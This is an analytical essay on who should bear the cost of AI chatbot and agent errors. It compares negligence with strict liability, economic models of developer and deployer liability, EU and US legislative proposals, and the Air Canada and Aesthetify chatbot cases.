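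Other firms can also learn from negligence rulings. A judge who finds a shop careless normally has to say what precautions it should have taken, and its competitors can then take them too. Under strict liability, the judge doesn't have to discuss precautions.

However, many cases end without such a ruling. Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related lawsuits over harm to teenagers from chatbots. The trial court had already refused to dismiss *Garcia*, but because of the settlement, it never decided how a careful chatbot company would have behaved. Juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts, and hardly anyone takes a $100 loss to a court whose decisions other shops will read.

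A negligence suit can influence a company even without a ruling, because a plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to look for evidence of what the company knew and which precautions it rejected. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they have to pay. Under strict liability, a company may pay damages without such evidence becoming public.

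Under negligence, customers keep a reason to protect themselves. A contributory negligence defence can give them a similar reason under strict liability, but only for conduct that a court examines. A court might consider whether a customer with $2,000 at stake should have read the returns policy, but it is unlikely to consider whether she should have phoned a clerk instead of using the agent, or used it less often.

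Sykes points out that this is the activity-level problem again, now on the victim's side. He uses the economist Ronald Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher always pays, the farmer has no reason to plant something else or move his fields. Sykes concludes that strict liability tends to work better when the injurer's conduct that courts overlook matters more than the victim's, and negligence when the victim's matters more.

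For the refund agent, the shop's conduct matters more. The shop decides which topics the agent covers and how many conversations it handles, while a customer with $100 at stake can do little that is worth her time. But a business that places large orders through a supplier's agent every day can learn how often the agent is wrong and confirm the expensive orders with a person.

### *Indiana Harbor* and the harm that care leaves behind

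Richard Posner, a founder of the economic theory of accidents who later became a federal judge, wrote the 1990 opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, which American law schools use to teach the choice between negligence and strict liability. As Sykes recounts, a railway tank car began leaking acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic chemical, at a rail yard near Chicago in January 1979. The authorities evacuated the neighbourhood and ordered the railway that ran the yard to clean up, at a cost of almost $1 million. The railway sued Cyanamid, which had made the chemical, leased the car and filled it.

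The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, and Posner's court reversed. Posner treated negligence as the normal rule and saw no need to replace it where careful people can avoid the accident. Where care can't prevent accidents, he thought strict liability gives the injurer a reason to make them rarer or less harmful by moving the activity or doing less of it. He concluded that care could have prevented this leak, because a carefully maintained tank car poses a negligible danger. He therefore found "no compelling reason to move to a regime of strict liability".

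The refund agent does not fit that description, because even after testing and monitoring it makes 3,000 wrong promises a year, and they cost customers more than the shop spends on precautions. By Posner's reasoning, this favours strict liability, which would make the shop consider returning some conversations to its clerks. But he also weighed how serious the accidents are and how unusual the activity is. A wrong promise about a lamp does little harm, and many shops use chatbots.

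Sykes thinks the outcome of the case was sensible but criticises the reasoning. When a lot of harm remains after due care, the choice of rule matters more, because it decides who bears that harm. This alone doesn't show that the injurer should bear it, since victims may also be able to change what they do. Posner's model case for strict liability was an 1822 decision about a balloonist who came down in a New York vegetable garden, where a crowd trampled the plants. Sykes accepts that example, because no gardener would change his plans for fear of balloons. The stranger whose address the agent gives out is in much the same position as the gardener, unlike a customer who could read the policy.

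The proceedings after the appeal are more troubling for supporters of negligence. Posner had written that somebody's carelessness caused the leak. But when the railway asked the trial court to find Cyanamid negligent without a trial, the court refused, because Cyanamid had offered evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. Sykes observes that when several parties have handled something, a victim may be unable to prove which of them was at fault. One company may develop a refund agent, another may customise it and the shop may deploy it, and each can blame the others.

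*Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) calls Posner's reasoning "deeply flawed" and argues that his influence has made courts too reluctant to treat activities as abnormally dangerous. Even if courts became less reluctant, chatbots that handle refunds would be very unlikely to qualify as abnormally dangerous.

### When firms cannot predict the standard

The accurate-standard calculation assumes that the shop knows what the court will require. In Axios, Calo's remark that plaintiffs face a higher bar under negligence appears with a warning that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that such uncertainty has two opposite effects on a firm's choices. A firm that takes too little care may escape liability, which weakens its reason to spend more.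 But extra care lowers a firm's chance of being liable for everything, which can make it spend too much.

Suppose a shop with testing and monitoring still sees a 30% chance that a court will find it careless and make it pay the whole $300,000. Its expected bill, including what it spends on precautions, is $340,000. For another $50,000 a year, its staff could read a sample of the agent's answers. This would prevent $30,000 of harm and cut the chance of liability to 10%, lowering the expected bill to $327,000. The shop therefore buys the sampling, although it costs $20,000 more than the harm it prevents.

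Now suppose that courts can barely tell a well-run agent from a badly run one. The shop has a 20% chance of being held liable if it tests and monitors, and a 30% chance if it only tests. It expects to pay $310,000 with both precautions and $300,000 without monitoring, so it drops monitoring to save $10,000. The combined cost of precautions and harm rises by $100,000.

Craswell and Calfee found that modest uncertainty about the legal standard tends to produce too much care, while great uncertainty can produce too little. Deployers probably face both levels of uncertainty at present. A hospital that expects expert witnesses and a long trial has good reason to add precautions. A shop whose disputes go to a small-claims judge, who may never look at a test report, has less reason to pay for testing.

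Under strict liability, the shop would pay for the harm whatever the court thought of its precautions, so it would not have to guess what the court would think. It would turn down the sampling and keep the monitoring. Sykes considers this a real advantage, but adds that guesswork about care returns if courts allow a defence based on the victim's carelessness.

### When common practice lags behind

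A firm that doesn't know what a court will require may copy its competitors. If most online shops test their agents before release and never monitor them afterwards, a shop that does the same can argue that it met the standard of its trade.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand rejected the argument that following industry custom is enough to avoid negligence. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Only one line of tugs supplied its crews with radios at the time. Hand still held the tugs' owners responsible, because a suitable set was cheap and reliable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

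A court could say the same about shops that don't monitor their agents. For the refund agent, monitoring passes Hand's later test whether or not other shops monitor theirs. The customer still has to find an expert to testify to that, while the shop can point to its competitors at no cost. Common practice also counts for more in some professions. Herbosch explains that courts judge a doctor who relies on an agent by whether a reasonably competent doctor would have done the same.

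*The T.J. Hooper* also helps only with precautions that already exist. The radio was for sale and in use. The case therefore doesn't answer Weil's complaint that negligence gives companies little reason to look for new safety methods.

### Losses for which nobody owes a duty

A careless defendant is liable only if it owed the victim a duty of care, and Herbosch warns that deployers do not always owe one. American courts readily recognise a duty to avoid physical injury, but they are much more hesitant when the victim has lost only money, as most refund customers have.

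Negligent misrepresentation fills part of this gap. Herbosch says that a company using a chatbot to inform people must take care not to mislead them. That duty protects the customer who bought the lamp, but not the stranger whose address the agent gave out, since he never relied on anything the agent said. If he suffers distress but no physical injury, a negligence claim may fail however careless the shop was.

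Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". In his example, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, who has no remedy under existing negligence law. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The duty would cover fraud, but probably not an honest-looking mistake about returns.

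Replacing negligence with strict liability would not close the gap by itself, because courts can limit the kinds of loss either rule covers. Product liability, the form of strict liability people most often propose for AI, consistently excludes purely economic losses, according to Herbosch.

### Proving fault without opening the black box

Herbosch argues that the law requires someone to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact error. This is a reply to the common objection that carelessness can't be proved if nobody can explain why the agent made its mistake. Any shop can foresee that a refund agent will sometimes misstate the refund policy. The court can then look at what the shop did about that risk, which is more a question of people and budgets than of how the model works.

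A victim may still lack access to the shop's records. But Anat Lior, who argues for strict liability, told Axios that "courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". If a self-driving car runs a red light, she said, a court may infer fault from that alone.

The inference is reasonable because a well-made car should almost never run a red light. It is weaker for the refund agent, which makes wrong promises even when the shop takes due care. If eight of ten equal-sized shops test and monitor their agents and the other two do nothing, the careful shops' agents make 24,000 wrong promises a year and the careless shops' agents make 20,000. Without other evidence, a wrong promise is therefore slightly more likely to have come from a careful shop. If only five of the ten shops were careful, 77% of the wrong promises would come from careless ones. A court that inferred fault from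 every wrong promise, without letting the shop rebut that inference, would in effect be applying strict liability.

Ramakrishnan proposes limiting the inference of negligence to clear malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself. The jury could then find the developer negligent without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. He admits that either version moves negligence closer to strict liability and gives plaintiffs less reason to gather evidence, but he thinks it is wrong to put that burden on a plaintiff with a very strong claim for the public's benefit.

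For ordinary errors, the stronger version may suit deployers better than an automatic inference, because a careful shop can produce its test results and monitoring records. Herbosch notes that reversing the burden of proof would encourage companies to keep such records, and suggests that courts could get a similar result by treating record-keeping as part of due care. Monitoring would then benefit the shop both by catching errors and by providing evidence for its defence.

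### Proving that more care would have helped

The customer must show both that the shop was careless and that her loss would probably not have happened if it had been careful. Even a well-run agent makes mistakes, so the loss might have happened anyway. Herbosch considers proving that carelessness caused the loss one of the hardest parts of a negligence claim about AI.

Suppose the shop tests its agent but doesn't monitor it. Of its 5,000 wrong promises a year, monitoring would have prevented 2,000. Each customer can therefore show only a 40% chance that monitoring would have prevented her loss, and American courts normally require more than 50%. If nobody has better evidence, every claim fails. The shop spends $150,000 on testing and pays no damages, so leaving out monitoring saves it $100,000. A shop that monitored but didn't test would spend even less. Testing would have stopped exactly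 half of its errors, so claims against it would fail too. It would pay only the $100,000 for monitoring, while its customers lost $600,000.

A rule from medical cases offers a remedy. When a doctor's carelessness reduces a patient's chance of recovery, some courts award a share of the loss proportional to that reduction. Herbosch would extend this "loss of chance" approach to AI. Each of the 5,000 customers would receive $40, or $200,000 in total, bringing the shop's bill to $350,000. Monitoring would again be cheaper by $100,000, the same margin as under strict liability.

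Another solution, which the European Union considered but did not adopt, is to presume that a proven fault caused the harm. The shop without monitoring would then have to pay all 5,000 customers, as much as $650,000 in total, unless it could show which errors monitoring would have missed. Herbosch warns that without such tools, victims bear the loss and companies have less reason to prevent it.

Causation may be easier to prove for software than in medicine. Nobody can rerun a patient's treatment, but an expert could run a recorded conversation through the monitoring system that the shop should have used and see whether it flags the promise. If this worked perfectly, 2,000 customers would win $100 each and 3,000 would lose, so the shop would again pay $200,000. But a shop that skipped monitoring may not have kept recordings, which is a good reason to presume causation against a deployer that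 cannot produce its records.

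## The case for charging whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the loss should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, because that party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This approach avoids most of the questions about precautions and causation that make negligence hard to apply.

Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned the idea into a test for courts in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). The court asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. That party pays even if it was not careless. The judge only has to identify that party, not make the cost comparison that Learned Hand's formula requires.

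This rule is a form of strict liability, but the party that pays may be the victim. Suppose a garage orders parts every week through a supplier's agent. The garage knows which parts it can't do without and could phone the supplier to confirm those orders. A court might decide that the garage was best placed to judge which orders to confirm. The garage would then bear the loss from a wrong order, even if its decision not to call about that order was reasonable. Under a contributory negligence rule, the garage's failure to call would count against it only if it had been careless.

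To avoid the harm, a party has to be able to act as well as judge. The customer with the lamp knows best how much the loss would hurt her, but she can't make the agent more accurate. The developer can improve the agent's accuracy but has never seen the shop's returns policy.

### What the developer, deployer and customer know and control

| | Knows | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, its results on general tests, and faults that many deployers report | The model's accuracy, its built-in safeguards and the warnings that come with it |
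| Deployer | Its own policies, what its customers ask and which conversations went wrong | The documents the agent relies on, its topics, how much the shop uses it, and all testing, monitoring and human oversight of its answers |
| Customer | The facts of her purchase and how much is at stake | What she tells the agent, and whether she reads the policy or phones a clerk |

The same wrong promise about the lamp can have several causes. If the shop changed its policy in March and never gave the agent the new version, an employee could have prevented the error in ten minutes, and the developer could not have known about the change. If the customer told the agent that the lamp was not a clearance item, only she could have corrected that.

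But if the agent had the correct policy and still invented an exception to it, the cheapest remedy may be better training, because the developer can fix the fault once for every shop that uses the model. Suppose $300,000 of harm a year remains at each of 1,000 shops, and a fix that costs $2 million would prevent a tenth of it. The fix would prevent $30,000 of harm a year at each shop, far too little for any one shop to pay for the fix, but $30 million a year across all of them.

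A court can charge the right party each time only if it finds out which of these things went wrong. The more finely courts sort errors by cause, the closer they come back to holding a negligence trial, and the harder it is for a company to predict what it will have to pay for. Charging one party for a whole class of errors is simpler, but sometimes the wrong party will be charged.

When nobody can be sure who the cheapest cost avoider is, Calabresi held that the loss should go to the party that can most easily pay someone else to prevent the harm. A customer will not negotiate over a $100 purchase with a developer she has never heard of, which is a reason not to leave the loss with her. The rule is less helpful for choosing between the developer and the shop, because they already have a contract with each other. A large retailer can bargain over how reliable its agent must be, but a shop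 with two employees can only accept the developer's terms or find another developer.

Calabresi and Hirschoff's test also makes a single party liable, but sometimes the cheapest way to prevent harm requires two parties to act. The developer might improve the model while the shop watches for the remaining errors. If only one of them pays for the harm, the other may do nothing to prevent it.

### When both the developer and the deployer can act

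De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Their deployer, whom they call the operator, is an expert such as a doctor, a lawyer or an architect. The expert asks an AI system for advice before choosing between a safe option, which is worth nothing extra, and a risky one that could hurt other people. The model uses these symbols:

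- *V* is what the risky option is worth to the expert.
- *H* is the harm it does to others if it goes wrong, and *q* is the probability that it would.
- *d* is what the expert loses in reputation if it goes wrong.
- *p* is the system's accuracy, the probability that its advice rests on sound information. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is no better than a coin toss.
- *p₀* is the baseline accuracy that everyone knows the technology has. The developer can pay to raise *p* above it, but the expert can't see whether it has done so.
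- *k* is the cost of checking the advice, and *m* is the probability that a check exposes a hallucination.

Suppose an architect is considering an unusual design that is worth $20,000 more to her than a proven one. The design has a 30% chance of being unsafe, in which case it would do $100,000 of harm to other people and cost her $10,000 in reputation. Without advice she should not build it, because the expected loss of $33,000 exceeds the $20,000 gain. She can check an AI system's advice for $2,000, and a check exposes 60% of hallucinations.

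If the architect is liable, she bears every cost and benefit of her decision, so she makes the choices that are best for society. With these numbers, she ignores the system if its accuracy is below 22%, since even checked advice would be too poor to act on. From 22% to 67%, she checks each favourable recommendation. Above 67%, she stops checking because a check costs more than it saves. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it owes no damages and can't charge more for a better system if the architect can't tell that it's better.

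If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest. When the architect acts on favourable advice without checking it, harm occurs only if the design is unsafe, the system hallucinates and the coin toss comes out in the design's favour. The developer's expected damages are therefore

*q(1 − p)H/2*.

Perfect accuracy would save the developer *qH*/2 compared with no accuracy. In the architect's case that is $15,000, or $150 per percentage point, and the developer invests until one more point would cost that much. If the architect checks, she stops a share *m* of the hallucinations before they do harm. Perfect accuracy would then save the developer only (1 − *m*)*qH*/2, which is $6,000, or $60 per point.

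Even an incentive of $150 per point of accuracy is too small, because the developer ignores what the architect gains. A more accurate system lets her build more of the good designs and protects her reputation. When nobody checks the advice, a point of accuracy is worth $205 to society, and $55 of that goes to the architect.

The bigger drawback is that the architect stops checking. When the developer pays for the harm, she stands to gain $20,000 from building against an expected reputational loss of $3,000, so she builds whenever the system approves.

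De Chiara and colleagues' first proposition concerns experts with more reputation at stake, here more than about $67,000. Developer liability still distorts their choices. An expert may check too much, because once somebody else pays for the harm, a system so poor that she would have ignored it becomes worth using with checks. Or she may be too cautious and stay with proven designs, because she knows she won't check the system's advice and acting on it unchecked may put too much of her reputation at risk.

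### Why the best rule changes as the technology improves

The second proposition compares the architect's checks with the developer's investment. Suppose raising accuracy by *x* percentage points costs the developer $15 × *x*² per decision. The developer then adds five points of accuracy if nobody checks and two if the architect does. The table gives the value of using the system for one decision, minus all harm and the cost of checks and added accuracy. The last column is for a rule that makes the developer liable only if the architect checked the advice and did not act on a hallucination she had found.

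| Baseline accuracy | Architect liable | Developer liable | Developer liable only after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2,880 | $2,350 | **$3,140** |
| 60% | $6,120 | **$6,450** | $6,380 |
| 80% | $9,900 | **$10,550** | $9,620 |

Of the two simple rules, charging the architect works better than charging the developer until baseline accuracy reaches about 52%. Below that point, the system hallucinates so often that the architect's checks prevent more harm than five extra points of accuracy would. As the baseline rises, there are fewer hallucinations to catch. Above 67%, the architect wouldn't check under either rule, so charging her has no advantage over charging the developer, and only the developer can improve the system.

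De Chiara and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. Charging the operator can be better than charging the developer only if checking is worthwhile and baseline accuracy is in the middle range where a liable operator would check. Above some level of baseline accuracy, charging the developer is always better. It is also always better for decisions so safe that the expert would go ahead without advice, because the rule doesn't affect what she does.

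The conditional rule resembles negligence, since the architect escapes liability by taking a precaution. At 40% accuracy it does better than the other two rules, because she checks and the developer still has some reason to invest. But she also checks to pass the liability on to the developer. She would keep checking until accuracy reached about 86%, although her checks stop being worth their cost at 67%, which is why the rule does worst in the last row. Above about 86% she would stop checking, the liability would return to her, and the developer would have no reason to invest.

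The rule also works only if the court can tell what the check found. If the court could see only that the architect had checked, she could find a hallucination, build the design anyway and leave the developer to pay. At the 40% baseline, her checks would then cost money and prevent nothing, and the net value would drop to about $1,170. According to the fourth proposition, operator liability can beat both other rules only if the court cannot verify what the check found, checking is worthwhile, baseline accuracy is in the middle range, and the operator has little reputation at stake. De Chiara and colleagues add that these conditions may not be hard to meet in practice.

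Their third proposition is that improvements can do harm. Suppose the developer is liable and the architect has enough reputation at stake to check anyway. If she learns to catch 80% of hallucinations instead of 60%, a point of accuracy is worth only $30 to the developer instead of $60. Some cut in investment then makes sense, but the developer may cut too far because it ignores what accuracy is worth to her. Greater concern for reputation can have the same effect if the architect comes to demand more accuracy than the developer can profitably supply. A better baseline can also do harm if it leads her to stop checking too early.

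Splitting the damages does badly in the architect's case, although De Chiara and colleagues note that it would keep part of each rule's benefit. If she and the developer each paid half, a point of accuracy would be worth $75 to the developer, and she would have too little at stake to check at all. At a 40% baseline, the net value would be about $2,120, less than if either of them paid everything. She would start to check only if her share were about 78% or more. A court that divides damages by each party's share of the blame could easily choose a split under which nobody checks.

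### Whether the model fits a shop's agent

Operator liability fails in the model because buyers can't observe accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues consider this realistic because developers keep their training data and AI designs secret, but a shop can test an agent's accuracy without seeing the training data. It can put 500 of its own refund questions to two agents and count the mistakes, and after a few months it can see from its chat records how often its agent goes wrong. If accuracy were public, charging the operator alone would be the better rule in the same model. An operator that expected to pay for errors would pay more for an agent that made fewer of them, so the developer would profit from investing in accuracy.

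Real deployers are probably somewhere in between. A bank can afford thorough trials before it buys. A small shop may have only the developer's published scores, which can hide much of an agent's inconsistency if it tried each question only once. A developer can therefore expect a bank to notice and pay for an improvement sooner than a small shop would.

The model also has one expert checking one recommendation, while the refund agent holds a million conversations a year and nobody approves its answers. Monitoring is the nearest equivalent to the architect's check. Once the shop has tested its agent, monitoring costs 10 cents a conversation and prevents 20 cents of harm, so it is worthwhile, which is the main condition for charging the operator. If developers improved their AI models until the error rate after testing fell from 0.5% to below 0.25%, monitoring would cost more than it saved,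 and the case for charging developers instead would be much stronger.

It still wouldn't be complete, because the shop can do things that the expert in the model can't. In the model, only the developer affects accuracy, but a shop also affects its agent's accuracy through what it tells the agent about returns and which topics it allows. The shop also decides how many conversations to hand over. If it paid for none of the harm, it would have little reason to keep its policy documents up to date, however good the underlying AI model became.

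De Chiara and colleagues leave out agreements that shift liability between developers and deployers, and they assume that whoever is liable can pay in full. They acknowledge that the best rule would change if one party couldn't pay in full.

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, addresses that problem for ordinary products that injure people other than the buyer. As De Chiara and colleagues summarise it, charging the user alone gives the best result as long as users can pay and buyers can observe how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. If users can't pay in full, it may be worth making the manufacturer cover the shortfall.

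Suppose the refund agent gives out the stranger's address, an assault follows and the damages come to $100,000, but the shop has only $40,000. A shop that can lose no more than $40,000 has too little reason to pay extra for a safer agent. If the developer owes the other $60,000, it will either make the agent safer or charge more to risky shops that have little money. The shop still pays the first $40,000, so it still has most of its reason to be careful.

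Hay and Spier would hold the user liable first, while De Chiara and colleagues usually prefer to charge the developer, largely because they make opposite assumptions about what buyers can see. For AI agents, the best choice of whom to charge could change without any new law. If independent testers published reliable error rates for refund agents, small shops could choose among them almost as well as a bank can, and there would be less reason to charge the developer.

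### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) places strict liability for defective products mainly on the manufacturer. It covers products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

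"Manufacturer" here includes a company that develops a product, puts its own name on a product somebody else made, or builds a product for its own use. It also includes a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A pharmacy that bought an agent to advise on drug doses and presented it as its own could therefore be liable alongside the developer, and an injured patient could collect full compensation from either. The patient would not have to show which company was the cheaper cost avoider.

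The customer with the lamp would have no claim under the Directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. Its preamble says that pure economic loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability. The stranger whose address the agent gave out would therefore have no claim for the disclosure alone, though he might have one if somebody used the address to attack him.

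Europeans depend mostly on national law for losses that the Directive leaves out. De Chiara and colleagues note that the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have introduced a presumption of fault for AI operators, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. A business that buys an agent to answer questions about refunds therefore has little reason under European law to make it reliable, beyond what each country's contract and negligence rules provide.

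### American proposals

The Trump administration wants to rely heavily on liability to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety depends on making sure "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, points out that this doesn't settle whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over the same question.

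The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would settle it mostly in deployers' favour. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and Peter Welch joined as a sponsor in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. The bill covers financial injury, so it could cover a $100 loss on a lamp. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking express promises about the product. They would also be liable, however careful they had been, for selling a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

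A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A substantial modification is a change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. A shop that loads its returns policy into a customer-service agent is doing what the developer expects, so this would almost certainly not be a substantial modification. If a customer sued both companies under the bill, the court would have to dismiss the shop from the case on request, provided the developer was before the court and able to pay.

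The bill would therefore give the shop no reason to test or monitor its agent. If the agent made a wrong promise because the shop had given it last year's policy, the customer might also recover nothing from either company under the bill, because the developer might have done nothing wrong and its system might have no defect. She could probably still bring an ordinary state-law claim against the shop, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The shop's incentive to be careful would then come entirely from state law.

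A shop that builds its own agent would instead face the full set of claims, because the AI LEAD Act counts anyone who designs or produces an AI system for their own commercial use as a developer. Calabresi's reasoning partly supports this difference, since a shop that builds the system controls its design. But the difference would also give shops a legal reason to buy an agent even when they could build a more reliable one.

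If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place and can try to recover the money afterwards. This reverses Hay and Spier's arrangement, in which the manufacturer covers what the user can't pay. The rule gives shops a good reason to buy from developers with money and a presence in the United States. But it doesn't solve the case of the shop with $40,000, because the agent's developer would owe the remaining $60,000 only if it had been careless or its product was defective.

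Two proposals from autumn 2026 address more dramatic failures than a wrong refund promise. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). 葉 (2026), in the Chinese-language article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for developers and operators. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

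Asking more of developers makes sense for harms such as an agent breaking into other companies' computers. A shop that buys a refund agent can't easily measure whether it could do this, while the developer can test for it before release. Still, the deployer decides which systems and passwords the agent can use, and a liability rule that depends on what the deployer knew gives it little reason to find out what the agent is doing with them.

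Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care, and Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, strict liability for developers works best where checks by the operator add little. Such checks may well add little for an agent that takes thousands of steps a minute with nobody watching. The argument for strict developer liability is less convincing for refunds, where monitoring is well worth its cost.

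Calabresi's reasoning appears most openly in the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. The institute argues that frontier developers are "best positioned to prevent harm" because they alone control the design of their models, yet they face the least accountability. This argument is strong for faults in the model itself, but it doesn't extend to an out-of-date returns policy or a shop's decision to let its agent discuss clearance items.

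None of the federal proposals is close to certain to pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Unless Congress acts, a customer who relies on a shop's chatbot and loses money will have to sue under her state's ordinary law.

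## What courts have decided about chatbots that mislead customers

The best-known decision on a claim of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about a refund. The chatbot made almost exactly the same mistake as the refund agent.

### The bereavement fare

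Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved passengers. Its chatbot said that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the airline's website where Air Canada stated that it did not accept requests after the trip.

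Moffatt relied on the chatbot and booked two one-way flights for $794.98 and $845.38, in Canadian dollars. An Air Canada employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about late requests. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November and spent months emailing the airline about it. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

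Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case from written submissions. He treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had not used the term. Moffatt had to show five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement carelessly.
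- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- The reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full price for a last-minute flight. Air Canada pointed to the terms of its tariff but didn't supply the text, so he rejected that defence.

Air Canada also argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he found "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. People often quote the "separate legal entity" phrase as Air Canada's own, but it is Rivers's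 paraphrase of the airline's argument.

### What the tribunal asked about care

Rivers found in one sentence that Air Canada did not take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. He added that the airline had not explained why passengers should trust the page the chatbot linked to more than the chatbot itself, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. He did not discuss how often the chatbot was wrong, whether anyone had tested it or read its conversations, or what those checks would have cost.

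Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still selected from answers that employees had written in advance.

If an employee wrote this answer, every passenger who asked the question probably saw the same false sentence, and anyone could have found the error by comparing the script with the policy. Leaving it there was almost certainly careless. A language model writes a new answer each time and might misstate a policy once in several hundred conversations even after sensible testing and monitoring, so one false answer from it is much weaker evidence of carelessness.

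Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, or $812.02 in all. (His own figures should give damages of $670.88, but two of his sums are off by $10, both in Air Canada's favour.) The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and the price of the same flights at the reduced fare. If the chatbot had given the correct rule, Moffatt could have asked for the reduction before flying, and Air Canada would presumably have collected only the lower fare. If so, Air Canada had to return what it had gained from the error and pay another $161.14. Moffatt got nothing for the months of emails the error caused. An airline that expects only awards of this kind has little reason to prevent such errors, and even less if most passengers never claim.

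### The cosmetic clinic's chatbot

A German court has since held a company responsible for its chatbot without having to find that the company was careless. The company, Aesthetify, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments, and the chatbot on its website answered patients' questions and offered appointments. Its managing directors, who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors without specialist qualifications. According to DLA Piper (2026), they are social media personalities with their own reality show.

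On 3 April 2025 the chatbot answered three questions about the directors' qualifications. It described them first as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in "aesthetic medicine", and then in "aesthetic treatments". The last two titles do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

A week later the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The association demanded €260 for its costs and a signed promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. Aesthetify had the chatbot switched off at once and then reprogrammed, but did not sign or pay. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on every point.

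The association relied on Germany's law against unfair competition, which forbids businesses to mislead consumers about matters such as their qualifications. It only had to show that the answers were Aesthetify's own conduct and could influence a patient's decision, so it didn't have to find a patient who had lost money.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell why it had given these answers, so they did not come from any human decision. The judges held that the answers still counted as the company's conduct because it had chosen to use the chatbot and could steer it, as it proved by stopping the false answers without difficulty. They compared the chatbot to a contract-drafting program that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had considered in 2021. The program's documents counted as its operator's conduct even though they were produced without human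 involvement. Aesthetify also said that an outside firm had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, but this was no defense because the statute makes a business responsible for its contractors.

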